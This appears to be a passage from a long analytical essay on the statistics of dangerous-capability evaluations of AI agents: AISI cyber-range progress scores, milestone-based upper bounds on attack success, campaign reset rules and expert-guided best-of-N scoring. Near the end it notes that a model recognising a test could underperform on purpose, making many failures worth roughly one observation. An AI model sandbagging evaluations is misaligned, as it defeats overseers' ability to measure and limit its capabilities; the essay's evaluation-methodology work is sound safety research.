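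The gain is also unclear at the probabilities that evaluators of agents usually face. Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, gave harmful answers to three kinds of request, for which the reference rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. With 1,024 samples in each of five repetitions, the average estimates of their best method were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Plain sampling with the same number of responses would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so any advantage appears only for the rarest event. There seem to be no published tests on tool-using agents. To run one, an evaluator would have to copy each agent's whole environment mid-run, including every machine on the network it was attacking.

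## What an average number of completed steps means

AISI reports its cyber-range results mainly as progress scores, which average the number of steps an agent completes over several end-to-end runs. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how often they finish a run.

### Two simulated attacks

The Last Ones is a company network with 4 subnets and about 20 machines. Its builders planted a 32-step route through it, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. According to The Decoder, AISI also marks nine larger milestones, M1 to M9, on a chart of the results. The agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Cooling Tower has seven steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*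 describes it as an attack on an industrial control system.

For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used, up to 100 million per run, and shades the area between the worst run and the best. In the April 2026 results, AISI had ten runs at the full budget for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but for three older models it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. It stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million.

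In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. Results for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered GLM-5.2, and AISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) gives the averages for both models. All results in the table are for budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

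| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | plotted only | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | plotted only | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By the time Kimi K3 was tested, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. According to CAISI, the most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 steps.

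The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower. The later checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model.

### From an average to a finishing rate

Suppose an agent passes every step with the same probability s, whatever happened before, and a run ends at its first failure. The chance that it completes at least j steps is s^j, and the average number of completed steps is the sum of these chances:

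average = s + s² + … + s^32 = s(1 − s^32)/(1 − s).

The chance of finishing is s^32.

| Pass rate per step | Average steps | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

The average is most useful near the top of this table. If an evaluator tests two agents with pass rates of 0.80 and 0.90 ten times each, there is a 70% chance that neither agent finishes the task in any run. Both completion counts are then zero, but the average numbers of completed steps will usually differ by several steps.

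The average number of completed steps loses its advantage over a count of completions for telling apart agents with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.98. The expected gap is 8 steps, but individual runs have a standard deviation of about 11 steps, so the gap between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 5. The expected gap in finishing rates is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 20. Both expected gaps are therefore about 1.6 standard errors.

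Real agents needn't have a constant pass rate, and then the average says much less about finishing. All of these agents average about 16 steps:

- One always fails at step 17 and never finishes.
- One passes step 17 only 10% of the time and every other step 99% of the time. It finishes 7% of its runs.
- One passes every step about 95.3% of the time and finishes 22%.
- One fails at the first step in half of its runs and completes everything in the other half, so it finishes 50%.

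No agent with this average can finish more than half of its runs. If the agent finishes a fraction p of its runs, those runs alone contribute 32p steps to the average, so p is at most the average divided by 32. An average of 22 would allow any finishing rate from zero to 69%. These limits apply to the agent's true average, which ten runs estimate only roughly. The step counts, like any milestones recorded in end-to-end runs, do not make the estimate of p more precise.

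For Opus 4.6, a constant pass rate looks unlikely. An agent with a constant rate and an average of 16 steps would have a 9% chance of failing all ten runs. It would also get past step 22 in a third of its runs, but no run by any model did so in AISI's earlier results on the range, from February. If those results include the ten runs behind the average of 16, the chance that none of the ten would get past step 22 under a constant rate is about 2%. Opus 4.6 probably met one or more steps in the second half that were much harder for it than the rest.

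An evaluator who knows the average and the number of completed runs can work out how far the failed runs got on average. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. The three that finished account for 96, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps. If the pass rate were the same at every step and gave the same overall average of 22, the failed runs would have averaged 13 or 14 steps. This model too seems to have failed later than a constant rate would predict, although seven runs are weak evidence.

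Leaving out finished runs also changes the comparison between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 has the higher average, 17 steps against 16, but its single finished run contributed 32 steps and its other nine averaged only about 15. Kimi K3 has shown that it can finish the task, which Opus 4.6 has not, but its typical run got no further than Opus 4.6's.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that stops most of the runs that reach it. GLM-5.2 may have hit one. AISI found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Its low average therefore does not come from slow or unreliable work early in the attack.

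The curve doesn't show why the model stalled. As AISI points out, the model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a plan over a long run. Starting GLM-5.2 from a prepared state just before the difficult step, with a tidy record and a full token budget, could help separate these explanations. If it still failed, the step itself would be the likely problem. If it passed easily, the more likely problem would be what it had accumulated on the way, or the tokens it had already used, in the original run.

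When an agent gets stuck on one step, its ability on later steps goes untested. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so it hardly had a chance to attack the industrial systems. AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. A low progress score on Cooling Tower could therefore come from an agent that is weak at industrial attacks or from one that is strong at them but cannot get through the office network.

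A bottleneck can also make the average a misleading measure of how far an agent is from finishing the attack. In the example with a 10% pass rate at step 17, suppose a new model raises that rate to 90% and improves at nothing else. The average rises from 16 to 26 steps and the finishing rate from 7% to 66%. The old model lacked only the skill for step 17, although its average made it seem to have half of the attack still to learn.

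### Steps of unequal size

Counting steps treats each one as the same amount of progress, but the results on AISI's two ranges suggest that steps can differ greatly in difficulty. The later Mythos checkpoint finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 60% of runs and all seven steps of Cooling Tower in 30%. If the steps within each range were equally hard, the pass rate per step would be 98.4% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. By this rough estimate, a step on Cooling Tower was ten times as likely to stop the agent as a step on The Last Ones.

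One alternative is to weight each step by the time an expert would need for it. A run's score is then the expert hours for its completed steps divided by the expert hours for the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an expert needs 15 minutes for each of the first 16 and an hour for each of the last 16, or 20 hours in total. Agent A always completes exactly 16 steps. Agent B completes the whole attack in 40% of its runs and four steps in the rest.

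| | Average steps | Average expert hours | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16 | 4 | 0% |
| Agent B | 15.2 | 8.6 | 40% |

Agent A completes slightly more steps on average, but agent B scores more than twice as high when steps are weighted by expert hours. Agent B is also the only one that ever takes over the network. The weighted score gives the more sensible ranking here, but only because the late steps are the ones that take experts longest.

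There is some evidence for weighting steps by expert time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. This minimum grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

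But this relationship describes the work in successful runs, not how likely an agent is to succeed. AISI notes that agents fail at some things people do quickly and manage others that people find hard. The hours are also uncertain. In AISI's separate collection of short security tasks, experts were timed on just over a third, and the times for the rest are estimates. Weighting 32 steps by estimated hours adds 32 more numbers that may be wrong.

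Partial scores also don't show which part of a task an agent can do, so anyone worried about finished attacks also needs the number of tasks the agent completed. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. It records how far the agent gets through a series of increasingly serious results, the last of which is full control of the program. CAISI gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but Kimi K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

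### The token budget

The average number of completed steps depends on the token budget as well as the model. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model in the table above would have had zero completions at 10 million, including the one that finished six runs out of ten.

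A token limit cuts off the longest work first. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's short security tasks for the first time when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates on these tasks rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

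If the average is still rising at the token limit, it is a lower bound on what the agent would do with more tokens. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If the average has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help much, and the evaluator should look for a bottleneck. The evaluator should also check the runs individually, because a flat average can hide one run that is still advancing after the others have stopped.

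Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. AISI measured this with time horizons, the length of task (by how long an expert would take) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An institute that keeps its budget fixed so that results stay comparable may therefore understate how fast capability is growing.

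Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ widely in price. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.6 run, an attacker could make 71 runs with the DeepSeek model. The extra runs would help a great deal if the cheaper model succeeded occasionally, but hardly at all if it failed at the same step every time.

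### What ten runs can show

Ten runs give a very imprecise estimate of the completion rate. If 3 of the 10 finish, the 95% interval for the true rate is 7% to 65%. If 6 finish, it is 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap widely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same finishing rate, chance would still split nine completions in twenty runs at least this unevenly in favour of the later version 18% of the time. The later version may well be better, and its completions on Cooling Tower support that, but the counts on The Last Ones do not establish it. The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs on this one network with this budget.

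The shaded band on AISI's charts shows the range from the worst run to the best. It is easily mistaken for a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about the true average. Adding runs tends to widen the band and narrow a confidence interval. With ten runs, the next one has up to a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of falling outside the band, and with five runs up to a 1 in 3 chance.

The band's upper edge is useful for a safety evaluation because it shows whether the agent finished all 32 steps in any run. But the edge is at 32 whether one run finished or nine did, so it is the same for Kimi K3 and the later Mythos checkpoint. The band also doesn't show whether most runs stopped at the same step or spread out evenly, which would help someone looking for a bottleneck. A plot of each run's final step would show this with only ten points.

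For models with fewer runs beyond 10 million tokens, both the line and the band can shift at that point simply because the set of runs changes. Suppose ten runs end at 10 million tokens with an average of 7 steps, while five others average 10 steps at that point and continue. The average across all fifteen runs is 8, but the line rises to 10 immediately afterwards because only the five better runs remain.

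### Smooth scores and sudden jumps

The table of constant pass rates illustrates the argument that progress scores show steady improvement before completions appear. Cutting the failure rate per step from 20% to 10% raises the average from 4.0 to 8.7 steps, but completions are still too rare to expect any in ten runs. A further cut to 2% raises the completion rate from 3% to 52%.

The early results on The Last Ones fit this argument, because the average rose for 18 months while no model finished. The next results fit it less well. From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average rose from 16 to 22, which does look less abrupt than the rise in completions from none to three. But an average of 16 is compatible with any finishing rate up to 50%, so nobody could have predicted from it that completions were about to begin. The rise in completions is also uncertain, because if both models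 had the same finishing rate, all three completions would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A real rise over Opus 4.6 is much harder to doubt with the later checkpoint, which had six completions, a split that chance alone would produce only about 0.5% of the time.

There is also evidence that capability itself rose unusually fast that spring. Time horizons are a continuous measure, and AISI had estimated that they were doubling every 4.7 months on its short security tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, so the jump was not just a product of pass-or-fail scoring. The size of the jump is hard to judge because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the measure could therefore barely distinguish it from a better model.

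An average over many tasks can rise gradually even when each task switches abruptly from failure to success, because the tasks become solvable at different times. The average can also hide losses. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A single range has fewer parts to average over, and its step count can also jump when agents get past one bottleneck.

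AISI's Zero Energy range shows how little warning a pass-or-fail record gives. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs (95% interval 74% to 100%). The router error that gave the newer models extra access may partly explain the surprise. Help Net Security reports a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, so a 50-million-token limit would have turned at least half of the 12 successes into failures.

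GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero does not show whether it came close. A progress score might, but Zero Energy has no planted route and so no ready-made list of steps to count. An evaluator could instead record which parts of the network the agent controls. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research domains, and the goal is in the research domain. Control of the other two would indicate progress regardless of how the agent gained it, but an agent that went straight for the research domain would show no progress on this score until it succeeded.

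## What a record of failures can rule out

When an agent fails every run at every milestone, the product of the measured pass rates is zero. That estimate is hardly believable, so evaluators instead report an upper limit on the success rate for the whole task. Dividing the task into milestones greatly lowers that limit, but only under an assumption about how success at one milestone affects the chance of success at the next.

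### Forty failures

Phuong and colleagues had such a record for "Implement paper", a self-proliferation task with four milestones, where Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who reanalysed the case in October 2026, give the published upper limit on the chance of success in one end-to-end run as below 1 in 2,700, at a probability of 97.5%. Both models are long out of date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed some ability in all four risk areas that Google tested, although it reached none of Google's critical thresholds.

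The limit of 1 in 2,700 is Bayesian and assumes a uniform prior for the pass rate at each milestone. A pass rate of q produces ten straight failures with probability (1 − q)^10, so high rates become much less plausible. After these failures, the probability that the true rate exceeds q is (1 − q)^11, and the mean estimate of the rate is 1/12.

The calculation treats the four rates as independent, so their product averages (1/12)^4, or 1 in 20,736. To find the upper limit, an evaluator can draw one rate per milestone from these updated distributions, multiply the four, repeat this many times, and take the value that 97.5% of the products fall below. Multiplying the four milestones' separate 97.5% limits, each 28%, would give about 1 in 150, which is too high because all four rates are very unlikely to be that high at once.

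### What the division contributes

Some of this low figure comes from the priors rather than the runs. Uniform priors on the milestones together favor a low success rate for the whole task, even if the evaluator chose them to express ignorance about each milestone. A uniform prior on an undivided task gives an average success rate of 1/2. Uniform priors on k milestones give an average of 1/2^k for the whole task, which is 1/16 for four milestones and about one in a million for twenty. With four milestones, the probability that the success rate is below 10% is 80% under these priors, compared with 10% under a uniform prior on the whole task.

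Engineers who assess rockets and power plants know this problem as the Bayesian aggregation anomaly. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, gives the example of a system that works only if both components work. In ten tests, one component fails once and the other never fails. After the tests, a uniform prior on the whole system gives an expected failure probability of 16.7%, while a uniform prior on each component gives 23.6%. When Guarro derived the system prior from the component priors before applying the test results, the gap almost disappeared, so the priors had caused it. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* concludes that some disagreement between the two levels of analysis is almost inevitable.

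In Guarro's example, dividing the system makes a rocket look less reliable, which errs on the side of caution. An agent that must pass every milestone has the same structure, so dividing its task makes it look less capable, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Other priors don't remove the problem. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With that prior, the average after forty failures is 1 in 234,256 for the four-milestone task, 11 times lower than with uniform priors. The same change only halves the average for an undivided task.

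A frequentist upper limit on the success rate needs no prior. After n failed end-to-end runs, it is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which gives 31% for ten failures and 8.8% for forty. The one-sided 95% limit is roughly 3/n, the "rule of three" that doctors use for complications they have not yet seen. Seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, a warning that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

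For a divided task, the limit on the whole task's pass rate is the largest product of milestone pass rates that leaves at least a 2.5% chance of every run failing. If each milestone has the same number of runs, the product is largest when the rates are equal, at 8.8% each in the four-milestone case. Raising one rate to 20% would force the other three down to about 4.7% and reduce the product by nearly two thirds. The limit is therefore 0.088^k.

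| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Average success rate implied by uniform priors before any run | Frequentist 97.5% upper limit after 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 0.78% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.25% | 0.006% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.39% | 0.00000036% |

With eight milestones and five failed runs at each, the limit is about 1 in 276 million. Every row has the same number of failures.

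Ranking the frequentist limit of 0.006% against the published Bayesian limit of 1 in 2,700 would be a mistake. The Bayesian limit describes what someone with those priors should believe after the test, while the frequentist limit comes from a procedure that errs at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true pass rates are. For this reason, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not compare the two.

The gain from dividing the task is more than an artefact, because failures at milestones can be far more informative than failures on the whole task. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones either 20% or 10% of the time, so that its end-to-end success rate is either 0.16% or 0.01%. Forty failed milestone runs are 111 times as likely if the milestone pass rate is 10% as if it is 20%, whereas forty failed end-to-end runs are only 1.06 times as likely and so barely help distinguish the two cases.

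Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Suppose also that a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of a set of fixed prompts, and an acceptable model to 0.05%. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to those prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the chance of a pass differs between the two kinds of model. Milestones increase that difference by replacing one very rare event with several that are less rare.

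### When one cause decides every milestone

Multiplying the limits is valid only if, after every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its pass rate from the prepared state. This is a precise version of the transport assumption, and it must hold for each history, not just on average.

For example, suppose the hidden common cause described earlier lets the agent pass every milestone in a share r of campaigns and none in the rest. The product of the pass rates for two milestones is then r², but the true success rate is r.

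If such a cause governed all four milestones of "Implement paper" and was drawn anew for each test run, forty failures would put an upper limit of 8.8% on r. The limit on the whole task would also be 8.8%, about 1,500 times the 0.006% calculated before, so dividing the task into milestones would not have lowered it.

Engineers who test safety software reached the same result. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) study systems such as the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor. Even when a system fails only if all its components fail together, they do not multiply the failure limits of separately tested components, because similar inputs can expose faults in different programs at the same time. Without any assumption about independence, N failure-free component tests support the same limit for the system as N failure-free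 tests of the whole system, however the component tests are divided. The same reasoning applies to the forty runs, with "passing a milestone" in place of "component failure".

A less extreme common cause can also make the calculated limit far too low. Suppose the agent starts 1% of its runs with an unusually good plan, which lets it pass each milestone 90% of the time, and never passes a milestone in its other runs. If the plan is drawn independently for each test run, there is a 70% chance that all forty runs fail. The true end-to-end success rate is 1% × 0.9^4, or 0.66%, more than 100 times the calculated limit.

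The cap is still a valid upper limit if a golden state raises the measured pass rate, though the same error would make an estimate too high. The cap can be too low if the golden state is worse than the best state the agent could reach, for example because it leaves out something a successful agent would have learned.

A record of failures can also come from a model that recognises the test. Kaur points out that if a model detects an evaluation and follows a single strategy throughout, all the trials together provide no more evidence than that strategy reveals. Forty failures by a model that underperforms on purpose are closer to one observation than to forty. Its pass rate in the test would also not limit how high its pass rate could be elsewhere.

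An evaluator who is unsure about the cap can include that doubt in the calculation. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo) does this for a two-channel system, using the assessor's probability that the channels are no worse than independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly builds doubts about whether the tests are independent into a conservative limit. Even a small doubt matters. If an evaluator gives a 95% probability to a success rate of 0.006% and a 5% probability to a rate of 8.8%, the overall chance of success in one run is 0.45%, and nearly all of that comes from the higher rate.

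### From one run to a campaign

The limits discussed so far apply to a single end-to-end run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a record of failures implies about a campaign of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. Their answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all k milestones in a row. If each has the same pass rate p, the probability of completing the task within B attempts is approximately B × p^k, because there are about B places where a run of k passes could end. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k passes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose those attempts, so the probability is approximately (Bp)^k/k!.

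If a model has a 0.1% chance of passing each of four milestones, its probability of completing the task within 100 attempts is about 1 in 10 billion if every failure sends it back to the start, and about 1 in 240,000 if it keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by 16.

Both approximations require many attempts and a low pass rate. The first also requires B × p^k to be small, while the second requires Bp to be small, which is much stricter. In the example, Bp is 0.1, and the exact probability with retained progress is 1 in 275,000, reasonably close to the approximation. At a pass rate of 8.8% and ten attempts, Bp is 0.88, and the approximation gives 2.5%, three times the exact value of 0.82%.

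Many real tasks probably lie between the two rules. In a network attack, a stolen password may still work after a later step fails, but the defenders may notice the failure and change the password. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model such tasks with checkpoints, which divide the milestones into segments. A failure erases progress in the current segment but not in completed ones. With four milestones in two segments of two, the probability is about (B × p²)²/2, or 1 in 200 million in the example.

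The reset rule also determines how much testing a safety claim needs. Suppose a developer wants to show, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent with four milestones ahead of it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing in a million attempts. The developer needs about 1,200 failed test runs in all under full reset, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

Some milestones may need no tests. Suppose a task has one segment with three milestones and another with one, and the pass rate for each milestone is 1%. Completing the single-milestone segment takes about 100 attempts on average, and completing the longer one takes about a million. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone, so the risk is roughly the chance of completing the longer segment, about 1%. The preprint proves that, in the limit of rare success, the most efficient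 evaluators divide their tests equally among the milestones in segments that are still hard to complete and give a vanishing share to the rest. In a campaign of only 200 attempts, the single milestone would be a real obstacle, and under the same theory it would get about half as many tests as each of the other three.

### Counting where a success could end

The approximations assume one pass rate throughout, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove a limit that needs neither equal rates nor independent attempts, provided the cap holds. Under full reset, a successful campaign has to end with k passes in a row. With four milestones and B attempts, that final series can end at attempt 4, 5, 6 and so on up to B, which makes B − 3 possibilities. By the cap, each has a probability of at most p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4. Adding them up gives

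P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p_1 × … × p_k.

If the agent keeps its progress, the number of possibilities is instead the number of ways to choose k of the B attempts. The limit applies to agents that remember earlier failures, change their approach or receive guidance from a user, as long as none of this raises their chance at a milestone above the measured rate.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the forty failures to find how long a campaign could be before the risk of completion might exceed 1%. The product of the four rates is at most 0.0881^4, and 166 times that is just under 1%. Under full reset, B − 3 can therefore be as large as 166, so the campaign can have up to 169 attempts.

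This count is slightly too cautious, because a series of passes can begin only when the agent is back at the start, and some failed tries at a series use up more than one attempt. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts. It divides the combinations of pass rates compatible with the record into about 1.3 million boxes and checks that the risk is below 1% at the worst corner of each. The risk is slightly higher with a first rate of 8.3% and the others near 9% than with equal rates, probably because more failures then happen at the first milestone, where they use up only one attempt.

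If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures support the 1% limit for only ten attempts, which is no more than the evaluators made at a single milestone. With an 8.8% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, the probability of at least four passes is 0.82% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

The gap between the two rules varies greatly with the test's design. The next table gives the longest campaign that a record of failures supports at 97.5% confidence. The full-reset column uses the simple count, so its entry for the published case is 169 rather than 185.

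| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Permitted risk | Attempts, full reset | Attempts, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the test runs from 10 to 20 lengthens the permitted campaign about fourteenfold under full reset, but only doubles it if progress is kept. Increasing the number of milestones from four to six, with ten failures at each, has an even larger effect, raising the full-reset figure from 169 to more than 222,000. A developer could get an impressive number by dividing the task into more milestones and assuming that every failure sends the agent back to the start.

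Setup steps that always succeed also change the calculation. If one comes before a hard step and every failure causes a full reset, each failed try uses two attempts, one on each step, which halves the risk for a given number of attempts. In an example with three setup steps and three uncertain ones, counting the attempts spent on setup means that 63 failed runs, instead of 78, are enough to set a 1% limit on the risk over 100 attempts.

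### What the calculation takes for granted

These limits hold only if evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance and certify safety only when every run fails. If they would also certify when one run passed, or if they choose which milestones to count after seeing the results, the 2.5% error rate no longer applies. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the forty runs met these conditions, and they present the result as a conditional calculation rather than a finding about the Gemini models.

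The forty failures also cannot show whether the cap holds. Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates can fall short of end-to-end success rates, which is a reason to doubt it. The failures also put no limit on success by a route that avoids the milestones.

Many published results of zero successes could not be used in such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result from each of several developers. The OpenAI figure was a count of repeated runs on a single task. The Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, each of which the model had 30 chances to solve, and a Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Ten unsolved tasks with 30 attempts each give 300 failures, but because the tasks differ, neither 10 nor 300 can be used as the number of independent runs at one milestone.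 A reported 0% with no count is even weaker evidence, since one success in 300 also rounds to 0%.

The cap also fails if the agent improves during the campaign. Suppose the agent keeps notes on what went wrong, so its chance of passing a milestone starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. Test runs that always start without those notes would measure 1%. With the notes, the agent has a 90% chance of passing the milestone within 20 attempts, compared with 18% if its chance stayed at 1% on every attempt.

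## Measuring expert help when a milestone is never passed

If an agent never passes one of the milestones, the product of the pass rates is zero, however well it does at the others. An agent that passes each of three milestones in nine out of ten runs but never passes the fourth gets the same estimate as one that fails all four. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit from the failures, but that limit doesn't show how close the agent came. Phuong and colleagues therefore had a human expert help the agent past such milestones and measured how much help it needed. An agent that needs little help is presumably closer to succeeding alone than one that needs a lot.

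### Expert best-of-N

The procedure is called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to produce its next message, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sample N possible continuations from the model without carrying any of them out.
2. Remove duplicates and sort the rest by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first.
3. Have an expert read down the list and pick the first continuation that they expect to make progress.
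4. Note its position i, charge log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and let the agent carry it out.

The number of bits counted for a choice comes from information theory, where choosing an option of probability π takes −log2(π) bits. Phuong and colleagues gave position i the probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. Choosing the first position takes 1 bit, and choosing the sixteenth takes 8.1.

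A total of b bits converts to a probability of 2^(−b), which is the product of the probabilities of the chosen positions. For example, if the expert picks the first, third and second continuations at three successive steps, those choices count as 1, 3.6 and 2.6 bits. The total is 7.2 bits, and the estimated chance of success is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or 0.7%.

### Why the bits do not give a success rate

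Even the first position counts as one bit, which halves the estimate. If every message an agent writes is useful, it needs no help, but its estimated chance of success after ten messages is still only 1 in 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues use this to argue that no formula can turn bits into success rates. They compare an easy task with few bits to a hard task with many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total by at least a bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different success rates, so no formula based on bits alone can be right for both.

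Subtracting one bit per step would fix this example, but the method would still base a step's probability on the position of a useful continuation in a list, not on how often useful continuations are sampled. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled continuations are the same useless command and one is useful. Once duplicates are removed, the useful one is at worst second, so the method gives the step a probability of at least 1/6, although the sampled frequency is 1/16. If half of the continuations are useful but the three most probable ones are not, the method gives the step a probability of 1/20.

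### The correct weight

The standard way to correct for help is importance sampling, the reweighting that Yang and colleagues used with their altered models. Each result x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is its probability without help and q(x) its probability with help. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the same correction for generated text. For example, suppose an agent makes a necessary move 5% of the time alone and 80% of the time with an expert's help. Each guided success then counts as 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. If 80 of 100 guided runs succeed, the estimate is 80/16 divided by 100, which is the correct 5%.

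The same reasoning gives the weight for an expert's choice. Suppose a share g of the model's continuations make progress, and the expert picks one of those at random from a long list. Useful continuations then occur about 1/g times as often as they would without the expert, so the weight should be about g. At a step where nearly every continuation is useful, g is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

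The error is smaller at hard steps. If the useful continuations are scattered randomly through a long list without duplicates, the factor averages 0.31 when g is 50% and 0.083 when g is 10%. Much of the underestimate therefore comes from easy steps, and a long task has many of them.

At very hard steps, the error can go the other way. If g is 1%, a list of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a useful continuation, and the guided run fails if the list doesn't contain one. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. In the remaining runs, if the useful continuation is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the factor averages about 1/17, or 6%, which is about six times the true value.

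Even with correct weights, the estimate can be far off. Yang and colleagues warn of under-coverage, where the altered model rarely reaches the event in some of the ways the original model would. Suppose an agent succeeds by each of two routes in 1% of unguided runs, and an expert steers it to success by the first route in 99.9% of guided runs and by the second in 0.1%. A success by the second route has a weight of 0.01/0.001, or 10. In about 90% of evaluations with 100 guided runs, the second route never appears and the estimate is 1%, half the true rate. In most of the others it appears once and the estimate is 11%. If the expert never chooses the second route, no weight can correct for its absence.

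### The measured gap and a proposed replacement

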